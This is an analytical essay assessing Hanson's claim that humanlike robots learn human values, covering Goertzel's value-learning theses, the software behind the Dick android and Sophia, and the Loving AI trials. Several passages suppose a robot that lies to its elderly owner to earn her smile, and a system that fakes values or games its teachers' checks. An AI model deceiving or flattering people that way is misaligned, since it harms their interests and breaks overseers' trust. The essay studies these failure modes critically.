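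Those are good reasons to want such data as a supplement, but they do not quite show that a robot needs a human face to collect it. The web also has a vast amount of video of people's expressions, and a chatbot can already act and observe how someone responds, which a video cannot. A chatbot with a camera and microphone would pick up tone and expression as well.

### Knowing what people value and caring about it

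Hanson fears that machines will not care about our values, as well as that they will not know them. He is right to treat these as separate problems. A model that learned from text may be able to explain exactly why an act would be harmful, but that does not guarantee that it will refrain.

People can also understand others well and still treat them badly. A con artist may understand a victim's hopes and fears better than the victim's family does, and use that understanding to steal. Bostrom makes the point more generally in his orthogonality thesis, according to which how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. If he is right, learning more does not by itself make a machine kind.

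This does not resolve Hanson's worry, but it does not show that a human face would help either. If the problem is that a robot may not act on what it knows, more knowledge would not obviously solve it, whether that knowledge comes from books or from faces.

Face-to-face learning could even make matters worse. Suppose an elderly woman asks her robot whether her son has called, and he hasn't. She looks sad if the robot tells her the truth and smiles if it makes up a call. A robot that learns from her expression will learn to lie to her, because her expression at that moment shows whether the answer pleased her, not whether it was good for her. Goertzel's starting goal of having people seem pleased with the system has the same weakness.

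Hanson might respond that parents also teach with smiles and frowns, and most children still learn to be honest. But children bring abilities to those lessons that a robot lacks, as the comparison with babies showed. A better answer is that relationships last. The woman will eventually speak to her son and discover the lie, and a robot that has lived with her for years can connect her anger in March with what it told her in January. This supports long acquaintance, which Hanson wants, but the robot would have to remember well and give her later anger more weight than her earlier smile.

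### Goertzel's case for teaching

Goertzel tried to connect knowing human values with caring about them, using an argument about resources. His paper *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016) proposes two theses about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he had set out at length in an earlier essay for IEET.

Goertzel's Value Learning Thesis concerns a system whose intelligence grows from below human level to human level. As it grows, people teach it some variety of human values with reasonable consistency, through real interactions and not just in the abstract. The system also has little computing power beyond what it needs to meet its teachers' requests. Goertzel argued that such a system would very likely come to act on human values sincerely, because having them is simpler than faking them. Liars have to keep track of their lies, and people who move to a foreign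 culture often end up sincerely adopting it. He also pointed to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same. He suggested that reusing one's own mental processes to understand others saves effort and works best when both share the same values.

In symbols, let *H* be the computing power that a system needs to work out what human values require and to act accordingly. Let *F* be the extra power it needs to maintain a second, private set of goals and to judge when it can safely pursue them. An honest system needs *H* and a faker needs *H* + *F*. With a total budget of *B*, the argument works when

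*H* ≤ *B* < *H* + *F*.

A system below that range cannot manage human values, while one above it has enough capacity to fake them. Teachers might keep a young machine within the range for a while. But the genius machines that Hanson hopes for would have far more capacity than they need to meet their teachers' requests, so the argument is weakest for the machines that matter most. Goertzel could say that the values will be firmly established by then, but that is a further assumption.

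The thesis also leaves out the possibility that a system neither holds human values nor sets out to fake them, but learns to do whatever earns approval in the situations its teachers check. This requires no web of lies and may well be easier to learn than *H*, because the system can ignore every situation that nobody checks. The robot that invents a phone call to please its owner is an example.

Goertzel was partly inspired by Richard Loosemore, who had argued that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would not misread an instruction such as "maximize human happiness" and start putting people on dopamine drips. That would require it to ignore context it had used sensibly everywhere else, and its makers would have noticed such incoherence long before. This is a fair point about misunderstanding, but a machine could also understand what people want and still pursue something else.

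Goertzel's second thesis, the Value Evolution Thesis, concerns a machine that already has human values and begins to improve itself. It applies if the machine proceeds carefully, undoes changes that turn out badly and believes that a mind's pattern matters more than the material it runs on. Goertzel argued that the range of minds such a machine might become will closely resemble the range that a population of humans with similar values would reach by upgrading their own brains. He did not expect today's values to survive this process. Each step might seem acceptable to the mind taking it, but the end result could be "bizarre, outrageous or incomprehensible" to distant ancestors.

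This is much less than Hanson promises. Hanson wants machines to keep working for the long-term survival of humans, while Goertzel claims only that their values will drift much as ours would. Even that similarity is not very reassuring. If one in twenty upgraded humans would become a tyrant, the thesis allows a one-in-twenty chance that a given machine will, and the first superintelligent machine may be the only one that matters. Goertzel acknowledged that his theses were vague and "only very weakly justified", though he thought the same of Bostrom's. Goertzel and Pitt had already conceded in an earlier paper, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), that a method guaranteeing friendliness was unlikely.

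Neither thesis mentions a face. Goertzel's argument requires patient teaching through real interaction, which could be done by keyboard. His remark about mirror neurons comes closest to Hanson's claim that a humanlike form helps a robot's mind converge on ours, since a machine built like us might use itself as a model for understanding us. But the likeness would have to be internal, because when a motor pulls a robot's cheek into a smile, the robot learns what happiness is like only if something inside it resembles happiness.

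Goertzel hoped researchers would soon be able to test the Value Learning Thesis in the lab. To test Hanson's version, researchers would put the same learning system into two machines, one with an expressive human face and one with only a camera and a speaker, and give both the same teachers for the same number of hours. They would then watch how each machine behaved when the kind act displeased the person in front of it, or when it had reason to think nobody was checking. If both did equally well, their good behavior would be due to the teaching rather than the face.

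## What Hanson's robots have shown so far

Nobody seems to have run that comparison. But the makers of Hanson's robots have described their software in enough detail to check whether any of it learns what people value, and they have tested the robots with people in a few small studies.

### One exchange with the Philip K. Dick android

The Philip K. Dick android won an interaction contest at a 2005 AI conference. Hanson and colleagues described its software in the same paper that presented their surveys on the uncanny valley.

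A visitor might ask the android whether the world around us is real, a question that runs through Dick's novels. Face-detection software finds the visitor in the camera image, and the robot smiles in greeting. Speech recognition turns the question into text, and the program then has to find a reply that sounds like Dick.

It does this with latent semantic analysis, a method that compares texts by their patterns of word use. The software starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each passage of a collection. Here the collection was 14 of Dick's most important works, four volumes of letters, four biographies containing interviews, and 15 other interviews, speeches and stories. A technique from linear algebra then compresses the table, typically to a few hundred numbers per word. Words that turn up in similar passages get similar numbers, so "real" and "illusion" may end up close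 together even if they seldom share a sentence. Combining the numbers for all the words in the question gives a vector, *q*, and doing the same for something Dick once said in an interview gives another, *r*. The program measures the match by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (*q* · *r*) / (|*q*| |*r*|).

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 if the texts are largely unrelated.

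The program checks the length of *q* before it looks for a match. A greeting like "hi" contains almost no information, so its vector is very short. The cosine ignores length and would pair the greeting with one of Dick's remarks more or less at random, so a chatbot answers instead. Among the android's simpler replies, according to a visitor's account on ibiblio, it said its favorite color was green and, when asked about the President, asked which one the visitor meant.

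For the question about reality, the program retrieves 20 of Dick's past interview responses by cosine similarity and generates other candidates from its models of his conversation. It picks the candidate it estimates is most likely to be an acceptable reply. If the reply seems to break off too early, the program extends it. A synthetic voice then speaks the reply while motors move the face in time with the speech.

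For the android to learn values from this exchange, the visitor's reaction would have to change what it does later. If the visitor looked hurt, for example, the program could lower its estimate of how acceptable that reply and similar ones are. The published design includes no such step. The software tracks facial expressions, but it uses them to animate the robot and direct its gaze. The android also stores new faces, so it could recognize a visitor it had upset without having any record of upsetting them. The program counts a reply as acceptable if it fits the conversation, whether or not it is kind. Any values a visitor hears in the answers are Dick's, and the robot got them from text, the kind of source Hanson later called insufficient.

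### How Sophia finds something to say

Sophia appeared about a decade later. Around 2018, Goertzel wrote that three systems had controlled it: an editor for playing prepared speeches, a chatbot that chose among many templates, and OpenCog, which he had designed with general intelligence in mind. OpenCog was still mostly experimental, and most of Sophia's public appearances had used prepared speeches or the chatbot. Goertzel wrote that he and Hanson preferred not to use scripts because they liked not knowing what Sophia would say next.

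Sophia's replies can be unpredictable without being thoughtful. When a journalist writing for the World Economic Forum (2017) asked Sophia how it learned things, it replied, "What are your opinions on the Bitcoin bubble?" Goertzel, who was looking after the robot that day, agreed that it did not seem to know. In Quartz's *how smart is the first robot citizen*, he compared the chatbot to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and said Sophia "doesn't understand everything she's saying."

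Hanson Robotics has made larger claims. Its page *Sophia*, written in the robot's voice, says that conversations can "teach me about what you care about and what you value." This presents the third step of Hanson's argument as something Sophia already does, but the page gives no evidence that Sophia learns anything about people's values from conversations.

Smolaks (2019), in *Created in the image*, quotes a different account from Jeanne Lim, then the chief executive. "We hardcode her values," she said, so that nobody could take away Sophia's commitment to AI for social good. A "character bible" set out the robot's outlook, likes, dislikes and way of talking, and the company employed comedy writers. Lim also allowed for nurture, which she said was mostly machine learning. Fixing the values in advance is a sensible way to keep a public robot polite, but it is nearly the opposite of raising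 a machine to care. Lim also said that Sophia was really "an AI character" that could exist in a phone or a car, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its mind needs a humanlike body.

Hanson's team has published good evidence of learning for gripping objects, but not for values. Hanson, Imran and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Humanlike Arm Controller for Sophia the Robot*, trained a neural network to choose where to grip an object, using images in which people had labeled 5,110 good grips and 2,909 bad ones. The network then succeeded on 87% of objects it had not seen before, although the team had not yet tested it on Sophia. The same paper lists memory, drives and motives among the robot's features, but only "in a preliminary form", and reports no comparable test of them. A similar test of value learning could check how the robot treated strangers in situations it had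 not encountered before.

Large language models have since changed what a robot like Sophia could say. Sophia's chatbot mostly chose from prewritten lines, so it had no suitable reply when none of them fit. A language model composes a new reply and can keep track of a long conversation. Sophia's developers had tried a modest version of this by 2016, when some of the robot's dialogue came from statistical models trained on Dick's novels. The company's page on Sophia mentions neural networks and expert systems but not large language models, so it doesn't make clear how much of the robot's current conversation comes from one.

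A more articulate Sophia would do little to support Hanson's argument. A language model could let Sophia speak sensibly about grief or loyalty, but the model would have learned to do so from text before Sophia met anybody. A standard language model also doesn't change its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, during a conversation. It can use what a person said earlier, or notes saved from last week, but developers would have to collect the conversations and train on them to change the model itself.

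### Two trials with people

The Loving AI project used Sophia as a meditation guide. Hanson Robotics ran the project with the OpenCog Foundation and the Institute of Noetic Sciences, a Californian organization that studies consciousness. *Loving AI* (Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues, 2017) describes a pilot study with 10 people in Hong Kong. Each spent 10 to 15 minutes with the robot, which talked with them and led them through relaxation and awareness exercises. They filled in questionnaires about love, mood and resilience before and after, and a chest strap recorded their heartbeats.

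On average, people's heart rates fell, and they reported a more pleasant mood and more loving feelings, including toward robots. But the study had no control group, and a quarter of an hour of guided meditation might lower heart rates even without a robot. Goertzel and colleagues called the results "preliminary and inconclusive".

Sophia malfunctioned during one of the most memorable sessions. Eddie Monroe, who led the technical work, noticed that the robot had said nothing for eight minutes. He looked through the door's window and saw the participant and Sophia sitting opposite each other, the man serene, both with their eyes closed. The night before, the team had added software that copied people's blinks. The man later described a transcendent experience, and Monroe suspected it would have been less profound if the robot had worked properly. Goertzel observed that a robot can make people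 feel seen even when it doesn't fully understand them. That may do them good, but it also means that people's feeling of being understood is weak evidence that the robot understands them.

In 2018, Mossbridge, Mayet and colleagues reported fuller results in *Emotionally-Sensitive AI-driven Android Interactions Improve Social Welfare*. In the first experiment, 26 people met Sophia, and their loving feelings and mood improved significantly. In the second, 35 people had a 25-minute session with Sophia, an animated version of it on a laptop, or its voice alone and a black screen. Loving feelings rose again across the whole group, but the improvement in mood was not significant. "Unconditional love" rose significantly with the robot (p < 0.05), fell just short of significance with the animated face (p < 0.07) and hardly changed with the voice alone.

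This is mildly encouraging for Hanson, since the voice alone did worst. But if the participants split evenly, each group had about 12 people, and comparing two groups that small would reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. Mossbridge and colleagues also report whether each group changed, not whether the groups differed. A significant rise in one group and a nonsignificant one in another can easily arise by chance. And since the animated face did nearly as well as the robot, the result is better evidence for having a face than for having a body.

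Both experiments measured changes in people, not whether Sophia had learned anything or cared more about anyone. In the second experiment, software called OpenPsi gave the robot goals, each with an "urge" level, and chose the action that would best satisfy the most urgent ones. But the goals were often just to get through parts of the dialogue, and the words and facial movements came from a fixed stock. A neural network classified the participant's expression, with 63% accuracy in validation, and Sophia mirrored the emotion about two seconds later.

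Julia Mossbridge, who led the project, describes her favorite rule in Big Think's *Let's have her mirror everything but anger and disgust*, whose title states the rule. The team already knew not to meet anger with anger, something a kind person might learn from experience, and wrote it in. IEEE Spectrum editor Evan Ackerman made the wider point in 2022 about another android, in a remark quoted in Mind Matters' *Engineering Mag Editor Dislikes Androids That Make People "Feel"*: "Making people feel things is not particularly difficult for robots."

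In the earlier trial, which was about therapy, Hanson, Mazzei and colleagues worked with the Autism Treatment Center of Dallas to see how people with autism spectrum disorder (ASD) would respond to humanlike robots (*Realistic Human-like Robots for Treatment of ASD, Social Training, and Research*, 2012). They scripted a robot to deliver exercises from applied behavior analysis, a therapy that teaches skills in small, rewarded steps. The exercises focused on labeling and joint attention, which means attending to the same thing as another person. The researchers observed behavior, gave questionnaires, collected responses on an iPad and recorded heart signals. From the heart signals, they calculated the ratio of slow to fast variations in heart rate, which researchers often treat as a sign of arousal, though its meaning is disputed.

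Children and adults with autism accepted the robots, were not afraid of them and found them engaging. The abstract gives no sample size and mentions no comparison group. In it, Hanson and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest only that participants "may be more likely" to become more socially aware. The paper's full title makes a stronger claim, that the robots were "shown to" increase social engagement between people. Even if they did, the change would be in the participants. The robots delivered scripts, so they were not learning values from the people they taught. Scripts may be an advantage in this kind of therapy, because some autistic people find predictable partners easier to deal with.

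### Does a human face mislead people?

If a robot's lines come from scripts and templates, a human face may lead people to credit it with a mind it doesn't have. Hanson and colleagues warned in 2005 that realistic robots might create "unrealistic expectations", because people would presume the robots were as smart as humans and be disappointed to find they were not.

With Sophia, the greater danger was that people would not find out how limited the robot was. Sophia received enormous publicity when Saudi Arabia gave it citizenship. On the *Tonight Show*, Jimmy Fallon asked whether Sophia was "basically alive", and Hanson replied, "Oh yeah, she is basically alive." Quartz judged that Sophia was probably running its chatbot at the time. Hanson may have been playing along with a comedian, but viewers had no easy way to tell.

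In January 2018 Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, criticized Sophia in posts that The Daily Dot reproduced. He wrote that Sophia "is to AI as prestidigitation is to real magic" and proposed calling it "Potemkin AI" or "Wizard-of-Oz AI". In reply to a post in Sophia's name about feeling hurt, he wrote, "It's not hurt. It's a puppet." He granted that the puppet was mechanically sophisticated, but he objected that many people believed it was intelligent, when it had no feelings or opinions and understood nothing it said.

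Goertzel replied that he had never presented Sophia as nearly as intelligent as a person, and that people enjoyed talking to it, according to Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*. He also attacked Facebook for spreading Russian propaganda, which has no bearing on Sophia. His technical accounts were candid, but far more people saw the talk show. The Verge recalled that month that he had earlier defended the illusion, saying it encouraged people to believe in AI progress. That defense undercuts his reply to LeCun, because the illusion can only have this effect on people who think Sophia is more advanced than it is. Goertzel asked whether Sophia's creators had a duty to do more than post clear information online, but he left the question open and called such controversies "somewhat peripheral".

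According to Analytics India Magazine, Hanson answered that Sophia is an artwork as well as a research platform, with uses in therapy and education. Art is a reasonable defense against a charge of fraud, since actors aren't lying when they play a role, but theater audiences know they are watching a performance. Hanson's larger argument also requires people to treat the robot as a companion rather than a character, so the more he relies on this defense, the less Sophia's popularity supports his plan.

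The philosopher Eric Litwack considers robots as art in *The Aesthetics of Humanoid Robot Design* (2025). He defends "moderate moralism", the view that a work's ethical flaws can sometimes count against it as art. He borrows an example from the philosopher Berys Gaut, a joke so offensive that it fails as a joke. Litwack argues that a robot designed to help humanity is similarly flawed as a design if it harms people, however impressive it looks. He expects very realistic robots to distort our emotional and moral judgments about what counts as a person. He suggests an international moratorium on making and distributing them, perhaps for one or two years, while the public and researchers discuss what to do.

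Moderate moralism is a way to judge harmful robots, but it can't establish that Hanson's robots are harmful, and Litwack mostly predicts the harm instead of documenting it. He also objects specifically to robots that are "difficult to distinguish from human beings". He names Sophia as an example of a highly realistic android, yet Sophia usually appears with a transparent skull that shows its machinery. Litwack quotes the roboticist Alan Winfield, who said in 2015 that people should always be able to "pull the curtain aside to reveal the machine". Sophia's skull reveals the hardware, but not who wrote the robot's lines. Telling the audience which replies were scripted would address that more directly than banning realistic faces.

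Winfield complained about robots that look human but are "not much smarter than a washing machine". Language models have made that comparison out of date, but they don't show that a robot feels anything, and they can make a false impression of feeling more convincing. Digital Journal's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) quotes the promise that such a robot "will never betray you" and "will love you unconditionally." The Loving AI team had the more careful goal of using robots to "express unconditional love", but a lonely buyer could easily miss the difference between expressing love and feeling it.
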